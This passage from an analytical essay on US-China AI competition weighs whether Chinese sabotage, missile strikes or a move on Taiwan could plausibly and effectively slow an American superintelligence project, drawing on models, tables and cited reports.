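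The formula adds the loss from war to the danger from American AI that remains after the attack, which is a little crude because a major war might well end the American project too. If war replaced the remaining danger instead of adding to it, the acceptable risk would rise from 5 to about 6 percent in the first row and from 73 to about 79 percent in the last, which isn't enough to change the argument.

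### Which attack would be worth the risk?

A government that decides to act doesn't have to choose the most violent option. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hacking American laboratories would remove 10 percent of the danger and carry a 1 percent chance of major war, while missile strikes would remove 50 percent and carry a 30 percent chance. The next table shows the gain from each option over waiting, as a percentage of the loss from a major war, with *L* again equal to *W*.

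| Chance that the United States gains an advantage and uses it (*p* × *q*) | Hacking | Missile strikes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | −20 | Hacking |
| 70% | +6 | +5 | Hacking |
| 81% | +7.1 | +10.5 | Missile strikes |

In the first row, hacking makes sense for leaders who would never consider missiles. In the second, missile strikes are better than waiting but still worse than hacking. To make missile strikes the sensible choice, a scenario therefore has to show both that China's position has become intolerable and that strikes would do better than quieter methods, by enough to make up for the extra risk of war.

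This may help explain why MAIM's prediction of sabotage seems plausible for mild forms of sabotage. Delaney gave a 60 percent chance that China would attack and set American AI back by at least six months, if China expected an American monopoly to end its power. That condition is about what would happen *if* the United States developed superintelligence alone, so it implies a high *q* but little about *p*. With *q* at 0.9 and the other numbers as in the first row of the earlier table, China should accept a risk of war of about 11 percent. A cyberattack might carry no more risk than that, depending on how strongly Beijing expected Washington to respond. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the United States might see an attack on it as more serious than China intended.

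He also gives a reason why *q* could be lower than many writers assume. A decisive strategic advantage would allow the United States to defeat China, but not necessarily without significant losses. A confrontation could divert resources from very fast economic growth, disrupt profitable trade and, if some Chinese warheads survived, endanger American cities. An American president who could overthrow the Chinese government might decide that it wasn't worth it. Including the danger that the United States would lose control of its AI raises the risk of war that Chinese leaders could accept. If that danger were 20 percent, and independent of the 40 percent chance of deliberate hostility, the combined chance would be 52 percent, and the acceptable risk of war would rise from 5 to 6.5 percent.

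The three ways of averting an attack that Mueller discusses in the volume by Kreps and colleagues fit the same formula. Hardening and hiding AI facilities lowers *r*. Threatening retaliation raises the expected cost of attacking, though the threat is hard to make credible against limited or deniable attacks. Reassurance, such as through transparency or shared technology, lowers *q* and perhaps the loss as well. Lowering *r* has the advantage that the United States can do it without gaining Beijing's trust. But hardening could also lead Chinese leaders to raise their estimate of *p* if it looked like preparation for a secret dash to superintelligence.

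### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares an attack with doing nothing, but Beijing would have other choices, such as stealing a model, as it does in *AI 2027*. If theft or China's own research removed half the danger, an attack that removed a quarter of the rest would justify only a 2.5 percent risk of war instead of 5 percent. Delaney warns that a shortage of compute could keep China behind even if it had the same models as the United States, so theft may not remove that much of the danger. Sabotage could also make theft harder, because the Americans would tighten their security if they discovered the attack. Leaders with good spies inside an American laboratory would have to consider whether to risk losing them.

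Another difficulty is that even a very destructive attack might only delay the danger. The number *r* is the share of the danger that an attack removes permanently, so it may be zero for an attack that postpones American superintelligence by six months. The delay helps China only if it uses the time to catch up, protect its government, or negotiate.

An attack could also make the danger worse by changing American intentions. Suppose it reduced the chance of a decisive American advantage from 50 to 37.5 percent, but made Americans so angry that the chance of their using such an advantage against Beijing rose from 40 to 60 percent. The overall chance that America would gain the advantage and use it against Beijing would then rise from 20 to 22.5 percent, so China would be less safe even if the attack didn't lead to war.

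Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Such an agreement would make an attack unnecessary, but it has the same commitment problem, since either side might cheat. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control is badly suited to AI because civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. This might reassure a rival about a company's new model, but less so if the rival feared the civilian model itself.

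Time matters too, because leaders can usually wait and learn more. Waiting is risky if the opportunity to attack is closing, but sensible if another six months would show that the American project had stalled. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on preventive action in an AI race, notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. The formula can't show which effect would be stronger, because it assumes leaders already have a value for *p*.

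Finally, the interests of the leaders who would decide on war may differ from those of the population. A major war could kill tens of millions of Chinese citizens, while an American-backed change of government might kill very few and still cost the leaders their power, their freedom or their lives. For them, domination may be about as bad as war, though for most of the population war would be far worse. This is a reason to take the assumption that *L* equals *W* more seriously. But a failed attack could also topple the leaders. If they expected to survive an American lead by making concessions or accepting a smaller role in the world, starting a war would be the greater threat to them personally.

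### Attacks on nuclear programs

Governments have faced a comparable choice whenever a rival tried to build an atomic bomb. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps used cases from 1941 to 2000 to study when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear programs in countries without nuclear weapons. They found attacks more likely when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. They concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough.

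Two of these conditions fit the AI case, since China and the United States fought each other in Korea and their foreign policies clash. The third does not, because the country ahead in AI is a democracy, though that is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

Few attacks on nuclear programs have actually been carried out. Norwegian commandos and American bombers hit a German-controlled heavy water plant in Norway in 1943. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, and Israel destroyed it the next year. Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian reactor during the Iran-Iraq War, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in 2025. None of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, and in several cases the two sides were already at war.

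This record supports the idea that governments fear a rival's breakthrough enough to use force, but it is much weaker evidence that they will accept a high risk of catastrophe to prevent one. When Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq was fighting Iran and had no good way to hit back, so Israel's leaders would have had reason to attack even if they were willing to accept only a small chance of a major war. The United States also favored weaker targets when it made striking first an official policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to a RAND study, the new strategy emphasized terrorist groups and the states from which they might obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

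The closest precedent involving a nuclear-armed rival is from 1969, when Soviet officials sounded out other governments about a strike on China's nuclear facilities after fighting broke out on the Chinese border. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had a small arsenal, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. Soviet leaders decided against the strike, even though they had the military advantages that China would lack in an attack on the United States.

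There are a few exceptions, all from wars that had already begun. In 1991 Iraq, already under heavy bombardment, fired missiles toward Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona, though Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In 2025 Ukraine, fighting a Russian invasion, used drones to destroy Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. So a nuclear arsenal doesn't protect everything its owner has, but neither Iraq nor Ukraine was choosing to end a peace to stop a rival's research.

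Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that leaders will sometimes risk nuclear war to avoid a shift in power. John F. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds of war between one in three and even. Taken literally, that is far above the 5 percent in the first row of the table, and accepting such a risk would require quite extreme beliefs. But Sorensen was recalling the figure from memory, and Kennedy may have meant it loosely. Kennedy's actions are clearer than his estimate. Some of his advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A Chinese leader prepared to run the same risk might also begin with something well short of an attack on American soil.

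## Could Chinese sabotage or strikes stop an American AI project?

The available evidence suggests that a capable attacker could shut down one data center for months, but that China would find it extremely hard to hold back the whole American AI industry for long. This evidence is indirect, because no country has tried to stop another's AI development by force. It comes from inspections of data centers, American reports on Chinese hackers, a quantitative model, and Iran's drone strikes on Amazon facilities in March 2026. The likely effect of an attack matters because, even if Chinese leaders were very frightened of an American AI project, attacking it would make sense only if that removed enough of the danger.

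### How easily could an attacker disable a data center?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes some of the most alarming claims about American data centers. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. In November 2024 they toured an AI data center with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of such a site. The head of security guessed that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, during which a $2 billion facility would stand idle.

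Repairs could take that long because many important parts are on back order for years. Chinese companies make a large share of some parts and all of a few. Harris and Harris say that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. China could also send replacement parts late, which would be Beijing's safest way to interfere because it would not require an attack.

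Late deliveries, however, would be weak evidence of Chinese interference. Harris and Harris expect delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers to lengthen, and say this will be a sign that China is diverting parts to its own projects. But they add in a note that Americans would probably blame high demand or ordinary shipping problems, which also cause delays.

The figures for cost and repair time come from two unnamed people. The published text blacks out the method of attack and the part at risk, which is sensible but prevents outside engineers from checking the estimates. Harris and Harris also say that cheap additions to the building could block the least expensive versions of the attack, and that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for parts. Six months to a year may be a fair guess for repairs in peacetime, but a government that considered the site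 vital could probably restore it sooner.

Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two incidents that the brothers heard about from national security officials and data center operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data center. In the other, someone tried and failed to knock out a component whose loss would have shut a similar site for months. Perrigo does not identify the attackers, so neither incident is evidence of Chinese sabotage. An OpenAI spokesperson told him that the claims about weak security at AI laboratories appeared outdated. But Greg Allen, an outside expert at a Washington think tank, agreed that American AI companies are badly matched against Chinese intelligence. His example was criminals stealing Nvidia's secrets, which supports the warning about theft better than the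 one about sabotage.

China could also combine theft with sabotage. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then deniably sabotage the laboratory's further work while Chinese companies finished developing the system. A short delay might be enough, because China would only have to overtake the Americans while they repaired the damage. But China might still have too little compute to make full use of a stolen model, which is the weakness Delaney saw in theft alone.

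### What are Chinese hackers preparing for?

American agencies have found Chinese hackers inside systems that data centers depend on. The best-known group is Volt Typhoon, which the agencies attribute to the Chinese state. Joseph Lin testified to a congressional commission on China that the group stays in critical infrastructure for long periods to learn how it works and to keep the option of disrupting it later (*Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). Lin heads a technology company, but he draws heavily on government documents.

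As Lin quotes it, the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence agencies' yearly public report on foreign dangers, warns that China can prepare or carry out disruptive cyberattacks on American infrastructure. If the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, the agencies would expect "significant but recoverable disruptions to the transportation sector". The 2025 assessment said that Beijing could consider aggressive cyber operations if it believed a major conflict with Washington was imminent. Such operations would be preemptive, whereas an attack on an AI project would normally be preventive.

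The access Chinese hackers have prepared for a war over Taiwan is evidence of what they can do, but not that China's leaders intend to stop an American AI project. Lin thinks the aim in a crisis would be to slow American decisions and troop movements and make intervening more disruptive for Americans at home. Ports, railways and fuel supplies are the natural targets for that purpose. Hackers who can interrupt a power company's service might also be able to cut off a data center's power, but they would have a different reason for doing so.

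Sabotage could also leave China with less access to American systems in a war over Taiwan. If Chinese hackers cut the power to a training cluster, American investigators would look for the intruders and close the gaps they had used. The agencies also expect the United States to recover from the disruptions they describe, so an attack might only delay the project.

### How does deniability change the risk?

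Covert sabotage is less likely than a missile strike to lead to war, because the victim may not know it was attacked. When a training run produces a poor model, its developers may well blame their own code.

The same secrecy makes sabotage a poor threat. To make the United States slow down, China would have to convince Americans that it would ruin their next training run as well. Developers who blame a technical failure will fix it and try again. China could claim responsibility, but it would then lose deniability. Sabotage can delay a project even if the victim doesn't know who did it, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, but only while the attacks keep succeeding.

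Deniability also makes it harder for the United States to deter China. Harris and Harris want data centers secure enough that Americans could trace an attack to its source and credibly threaten to retaliate, though they do not think anyone can build an impenetrable one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage a significant gap in American policy. It recommends a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a shorter, less specific public warning. The responses might include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. Until the United States issues such a warning, China has to guess how severely it would be punished for a discovered attack, and it might guess too low.

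Each side may also use up its covert methods while the other strengthens its defenses, a possibility raised in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). A hacker who exploits an unknown software flaw often reveals it, and the victim can then repair it. After a few serious incidents, companies might disconnect their training clusters from outside networks and screen employees more carefully. MIRI notes that an attacker may have to try the milder measures on MAIM's escalation ladder to find out whether they are enough. If they are not, the victim has been warned to protect everything else.

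The paper also notes that a standoff based on sabotage requires projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival governments to spy on them and sabotage them. Companies that improved their defenses against criminals might unintentionally weaken the standoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly hard. If other forms of sabotage failed too, the threat would depend on missiles alone. They consider this dangerously unstable because an attack on the wrong data center, which Arnold also fears, would then risk nuclear escalation.

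*AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that foreign propaganda could stir up existing local resentment of data centers and the power and water projects that supply them. This would carry very little risk of war, but it would work slowly, and it would be hard to tell how much of the opposition the propaganda had caused.

### How long would physical attacks delay the United States?

A researcher tried to answer this in 2026 with a quantitative model of attacks on compute. The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the quality of the software. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given level of performance, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

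The calculation has four steps:

1. The researcher chooses a level of AI that the attacker wants to prevent, such as superintelligence, and sets the effective compute needed to train it.
2. The model projects how much compute each country will have. Worldwide growth comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and most of the information on where the compute is comes from the research group Epoch AI. China has about 14 percent of the world total at first and 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the researcher expects the United States to cut off some of its supply.
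3. A model of software progress from the group behind *AI 2027* estimates how quickly algorithms improve. More compute speeds this up, because researchers can run more experiments and use more AI assistants.
4. The model removes the compute that an attack would destroy and repeats the projection. The delay is the difference between the two dates on which the country reaches the chosen level.

The attacks range from a single blow against one kind of target to a long campaign.

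| Attack | What it destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against data centers | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, against the supply chain | The few factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, if it comes early |
| Medium | Large data centers and the supply chain together | Not much more peak delay, but a late attack still works |
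| Maximal | 90 percent of existing compute and chip factories, then 90 percent of new compute every month | Much more delay |

Destroying 90 percent of a country's compute would do so little because compute grows very fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of compute and plans to triple its total every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but construction continues as planned, adding 200 units in the first year and 600 in the second. After two years the country has 810 units instead of 900, which puts it only about a month behind schedule in hardware. It has also lost experiments and training runs, so the full delay would be longer.

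Attacks on chip factories avoid this problem by preventing the new compute from arriving. They are most effective early, when most of the compute the defender will need does not yet exist. By the time anyone has seen a working example of very powerful AI, the defender has already installed most of its chips, and the attacker must also attack the data centers.

### Pooling what survives

In the model, the defender's government may also take 90 percent of both the surviving compute and whatever companies build later, and give it to the leading AI company. The company then uses all of it for research and stops serving customers. The president does something similar in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, without waiting for an attack.

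Pooling can make up for heavy damage. Suppose the leading company starts with 25 of the country's 100 units of compute and uses 37 percent of them to serve customers, as the researcher initially assumes. That leaves about 16 units for research. An attack then destroys 80 units across the country. If the government gives the company 90 percent of the remaining 20, it has 18 units for research, more than it had before. The company would have less for research than before only if the attack destroyed more than about 82 percent of the country's compute.

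In the model, pooling companies' compute nearly cancels the delay from the medium attack, which hits both data centers and the supply chain. After a weaker attack on the supply chain alone, pooling can leave the leading company better off than if nobody had attacked. China could therefore speed up the project it was trying to stop if its attack frightened Washington into pooling compute that would otherwise have stayed with many companies.

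The researcher concludes that attacks on compute would set a determined country back roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most three years. Even a delay of a few years would require hitting several dozen sites, some of which might need several strikes against separate buildings or grid connections.

The researcher calls a first strike by China "almost infeasible". China would have to hit more targets than the United States would, with armed forces less able to operate far from home. Attacking the American supply chain would also reduce China's access to chips, since it relies heavily on imported or smuggled Nvidia chips. If the United States struck Chinese data centers in return, China could end up further behind.

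This judgment seems right, but it does not come from the simulation, which calculates only the delay once the compute is gone, not how many Chinese missiles would get through or how the United States would retaliate. Someone who believed China could destroy data centers with drones launched from inside the United States could accept all the calculated delays and still reject the word "infeasible".

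### What do the results depend on?

The compute forecast and the software model come from the same team as *AI 2027*, so the results are not an independent check on that scenario. The most important assumption they share with it is an intelligence explosion. If AI systems quickly make research more efficient, each surviving chip becomes more useful every month, and losing the others soon matters less. This is the main reason the attacker can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

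If software improved more slowly, the United States would depend more on hardware, and the same attack could cause a longer delay. But the American lead would also grow more slowly, giving China more time to build its own chip industry and its leaders less reason to risk war.

The intelligence explosion also changes how much a delay matters. The researcher wants to know whether attacks could prevent superintelligence indefinitely, and a delay of one to five years would not do that. But Chinese leaders might settle for overtaking the United States. Late in the race ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain, so a one-year delay would be four times as long as the gap.

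China would still need enough compute to take advantage of any delay. *AI 2027* gives American companies 70 percent of the world's compute and China 10 percent. At those shares, the United States would have to lose about 86 percent of its compute to fall to China's level, and it would stay there only until it rebuilt. China would also have to avoid a comparable loss in an American counterattack, which would be hard with so much of its compute at one site.

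The other major assumption is that the defender keeps building, spending whatever it takes to stay on its original schedule even while an attacker bombs its data centers. The researcher admits that private investors and insurers would probably be reluctant to pay for buildings that might be destroyed, and that the government would have to decide whether to make up the difference. If construction stopped in the example with 100 units of compute, the country would still have 10 units after two years, instead of 810.

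Attacked countries often become more determined, and an American government that had just lost dozens of data centers would have a strong reason to rebuild them. But it might instead decide that superintelligence was not worth a longer war and accept a treaty. The model can't be used to estimate which is more likely, because the American decision is one of its assumptions. That decision might matter more to Chinese leaders than the number of chips they destroyed.

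### When would Beijing consider a strike?

The researcher gives three conditions under which a physical attack might be politically possible for China:

- It would have to be obvious to the Chinese government, perhaps through espionage, that the United States was on the verge of superintelligence.
- Chinese leaders would have to believe that superintelligence would let the United States strip China of its power, for instance by overcoming its nuclear deterrent, and that Washington would use it aggressively.
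- They would have to consider the costs of American retaliation worth accepting, which means thinking the chance of a world war or nuclear war was low enough.

These three conditions cover most of the terms in the formula for weighing an attack, but they leave out *r*, the share of the danger that the attack would remove. So leaders could still decide against a strike even if all three are met.

The first condition creates a timing problem. An attack does the most damage early, when there are fewer data centers and most of the necessary chips have not been made. At that point, however, Chinese leaders would have little evidence that superintelligence was coming, and they might start a war over a technology that never arrived. By the time spies could confirm it, China would have to hit far more sites for a shorter delay, and most of the benefit of attacking would be gone.

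The third condition is hard to combine with an attack large enough to matter. In the model, setting the United States back several years requires destroying dozens of targets. If a handful of data centers were enough, China might use insiders to destroy them, or present a small strike as a limited measure and offer to negotiate. American leaders would then find it harder to justify an all-out response. But it is difficult to imagine an American president treating missile strikes on dozens of sites, many of them on the mainland, as a limited measure.

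The time China gained might also be less useful than it looks. The researcher expects the United States to respond by spreading its AI projects among hardened sites, putting them under military or intelligence supervision, and prioritizing weapons that could defeat the attacker. The researcher therefore wants more study of milder forms of deterrence, such as cyberattacks and economic sanctions. Their effectiveness is still unknown.

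### What did Iran's attacks on Amazon show?

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

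The strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three zones (separate groups of data centers) in the Emirates. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon said in September it could not restore data held only in one of those zones or in Bahrain. The first night's strikes may not have caused the whole outage, since *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (Arab News, 2026) describes another disruption later in March.

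These attacks support the claim that data centers are fragile. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras could keep out intruders but not drones, and Mike Chapple, an information technology professor quoted by AP, says such large buildings are hard to hide. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* adds that AI data centers are usually much larger than the cloud facilities Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. AI data centers also cost far more, an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity.

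Most customers worked around the damage from the attacks by moving to other regions, where they restored backups or copied data that they could still reach. Chapple says that Amazon can usually lose one data center without much trouble, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for the work. A large AI training run would be harder to move than a bank's app, because few other sites have enough chips to spare. But an AI company could keep copies of the model weights elsewhere, so it would lose time and hardware but not the model.

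The attacks are much weaker evidence about a Chinese strike on the United States. Iran was already at war, and it fired on the Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before, as Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports. The Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, not to slow AI research. An American company owned the data centers, but they were in two small countries without nuclear weapons, within about 200 miles of Iran.

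To strike an American data center, China would have to break a peace and attack the territory of a nuclear power across the Pacific. Chinese leaders could learn from Iran how much damage a drone does to a data center, but not how an American president would respond to the destruction of one in Virginia or Texas.

The aftermath in the Gulf gives mixed evidence about whether companies keep building under attack. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has still not signed a lease at a huge planned complex in Abu Dhabi, while Amazon and Microsoft intend to open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. The Emirates are considering spreading the Abu Dhabi project across the country, putting some of it underground and defending it with interceptors, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. A company that finds the Gulf too dangerous can build in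 Louisiana, where Amazon is already building on a large scale. If China attacked data centers in the United States, companies could move some work abroad, but Washington would be reluctant to let its most important AI projects leave and would have a strong reason to pay for rebuilding them at home.

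## Would an American AI lead make a move on Taiwan more likely?

A data center rebuilt in Louisiana would still need advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. China could therefore set back American AI without attacking the United States, which is why scenarios about the AI race often involve Taiwan. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese hawks consider moving against the island. But Beijing wanted Taiwan long before AI mattered, so if a war followed an American breakthrough, AI would not necessarily be the cause. An American lead probably makes such a war somewhat more likely, mainly by adding to the reasons Chinese leaders already have, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. US intelligence agencies do not list AI among those reasons in their public assessment for 2026.

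### How much does American AI depend on Taiwan?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures chips for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, in factories known as fabs. According to *AI 2027*, TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips, and the company's accounts also suggest heavy dependence. North American customers provided 76 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and Chinese customers 8 percent, according to TrendForce (2025). Nvidia alone provided 19 percent of revenue for 2025, overtaking Apple, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* (2026).

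TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, including Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. Its first fab there began mass production in late 2024 and made a $514 million profit in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). TSMC is now installing equipment in a second fab, which it expects to start production in the third quarter of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment will start arriving at the third fab in September 2027 and that workers are preparing the site of the fourth. TSMC scheduled the groundbreaking of a fifth phase for December 4, 2026, and has pledged a total of $265 billion to American chipmaking, according to ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026).

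Even so, most of the new capacity will be in Taiwan. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that fabs outside Taiwan could account for about 20 percent of TSMC's total capacity by 2028. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so the share for AI chips may differ. By 2030, the United States might have about 30 percent of the capacity for the most advanced chips.

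AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to their memory. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build a packaging plant in Arizona, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. Until the United States has enough packaging capacity, processors made in Arizona may have to cross the Pacific to be packaged. A war over Taiwan in the next few years would therefore cut off most of the supply of new American AI chips.

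### A new motive, an earlier war or a side effect?

Writers on AI and Taiwan make three claims that are easy to confuse. One is that AI gives Beijing a new motive for attacking. The hawks in *AI 2027* want to act because the United States has so much more compute. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, the American lead in AI is one of several motives.

Another claim is that AI brings forward a war that China might have fought anyway. Boyd, Gady and Nouwens (2023) give the clearest example in *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*. They wrote three scenarios for a workshop of specialists at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. In the scenario set in 2032, Chinese AI research has stalled, and the Chinese military fears that the United States will have a significant lead in AI-enabled warfare by the middle of the century. China's leaders decide that unification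 is "now or never" and order an invasion. But they also want to stop the United States from permanently basing a large force on Taiwan, which would alarm them even if neither country had AI.

*AI 2027* belongs partly in this category too, because its authors write in the slowdown ending that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway.

The remaining claim is that a war over Taiwan, whatever its cause, would slow American AI as a side effect. This is the main argument of the essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. Its author, who claims no expertise on China, thinks there is a decent chance of war before either government takes AGI seriously. A prediction market cited in the essay gave a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030, though the author thought the first figure a bit high. The author also accepts that advances in AI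 could affect whether and when China invades. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) similarly warns in its Annual Threat Assessment that a conflict might disrupt American access to semiconductors, but this warning does not address Beijing's reasons for starting a war.

If AI gives China a new motive to invade Taiwan, the United States could make war less likely by sharing the benefits of AI or promising not to use a lead against Beijing. If China would invade for other reasons, such promises would do little to prevent an invasion, but building more fabs outside Taiwan would still limit the damage to American AI.

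### Would losing Taiwan's chips stop an American project?

Chips already in American data centers would keep working, so the effect of a cutoff depends on how many more the project needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States needs 12 million chips to build superintelligence and gets 6 million a year, 5 million from Taiwan and 1 million from elsewhere.

| Chips installed when the war starts | Time to get the rest without a war | Time with a complete cutoff | Delay |
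|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1.5 years | 9 years | 7.5 years |
| 11 million | 2 months | 1 year | 10 months |

The real delays would probably be shorter, because production in Arizona would expand and better software would reduce the number of chips required. But an early war would do far more damage than a late one, as in the quantitative model of attacks on compute, where striking the chip supply chain worked best early. China would face the same timing problem as with strikes on data centers. Its leaders would have to either start a war based on a forecast, when 3 million chips were installed, or wait until 11 million were installed, when a war would gain them less than a year.

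Washington could shorten even that delay by pooling compute. If other American companies had a million suitable chips, the government could give them to the leading project and remove most of the delay in the second row. This would be harder in the first row, where the project is 9 million chips short.

China would lose chips as well. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that in a war the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have TSMC's plants in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. *Taiwan war timelines* therefore suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage in compute, but treats this as quite uncertain, because a war might disrupt China's own chip factories less than Taiwan's.

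A chip cutoff that hit both countries equally would preserve the American lead. If neither got new chips, American companies would still have seven times as much compute as China, based on the shares in *AI 2027*, and they could keep improving their software. To catch up, China would have to make chips much faster than the United States for years. China might still prefer a gap that stayed the same to one that widened, especially if it expected its own chip industry to improve.

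Taking over TSMC would help China more than destroying it, but would be very difficult. The essay predicts that a full-scale war would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. Even if the fabs survived, much of TSMC's advantage lies in what its engineers know, and they might not cooperate with an occupying army. Estimates of how long the rest of the world would take to recover differ widely. One cited in the essay is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, while another is that chip production could fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

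China might do better by threatening Taiwan's chip industry than by destroying it. The author suggests China could impose a blockade or seize some outlying islands, then demand looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology as part of a settlement. An American government that did not expect AGI soon might agree, because it would see the concession as a business matter. Such a deal would help China catch up, whereas a war would mostly slow everyone down.

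### Quarantine, blockade or invasion?

The three main kinds of military action against Taiwan differ greatly in cost and danger. In a quarantine, Chinese ships would inspect or turn back some traffic to Taiwan's ports, probably in the name of law enforcement. A blockade would use armed force to stop most or all traffic. An invasion would land troops on the island.

| Action | Effect on American chip supply | Cost to China | Risk of war with the United States |
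|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Small unless it lasts for months | Rises sharply if markets start to expect war | Lowest, though ships could clash |
| Blockade | Large once fuel and materials run short | Probably heavy, and greater the longer it lasts | Higher, because breaking it might require force |
| Invasion | Probably near total, perhaps for years | Catastrophic if it fails | Highest |

Finished chips are light and valuable enough to leave Taiwan by air, so a quarantine of the ports would mainly threaten the supplies TSMC needs. Its fabs use enormous amounts of electricity, and Taiwan imports most of its fuel. Participants in the London workshop recommended that Taiwan stockpile natural gas and called for more research on how long it could hold out.

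*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares a quarantine with a failed invasion. In the quarantine, which lasts several weeks, American warships escort merchant ships through without incident, and dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die in clashes. In the invasion, China loses roughly 100,000 personnel over several months and withdraws from Taiwan's main island, while the United States loses 5,000 service members. These figures are assumptions, not forecasts, given to the contributors so that they could estimate the consequences for China.

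In their chapter on the economy, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest think even a limited conflict would cost trillions of dollars. Exports make up about 20 percent of China's economy and support around 13 percent of its jobs. They expect the cost of a small conflict to jump when financial markets begin to take the risk of a full-scale war seriously. Beijing can therefore afford a quarantine only if it can end the quarantine quickly.

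This makes a quarantine a poor way to slow American AI. In the example with 12 million chips, a six-week interruption of all shipments from Taiwan would deprive the United States of about 580,000 chips, or roughly five weeks of its normal supply. To set the project back by a year, China would have to keep up the interruption for much longer, with rising economic costs and more chances for a clash at sea. Wright and Vest point out that China's opponents could exploit this by prolonging a small confrontation while denying Beijing its objectives.

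They reason differently about an invasion. They think China would start a major war only if its leaders were so committed that even trillions of dollars in losses had become secondary and might not deter them. But a commitment that strong would more plausibly come from the leaders' feelings about Taiwan than from a desire to delay American data centers.

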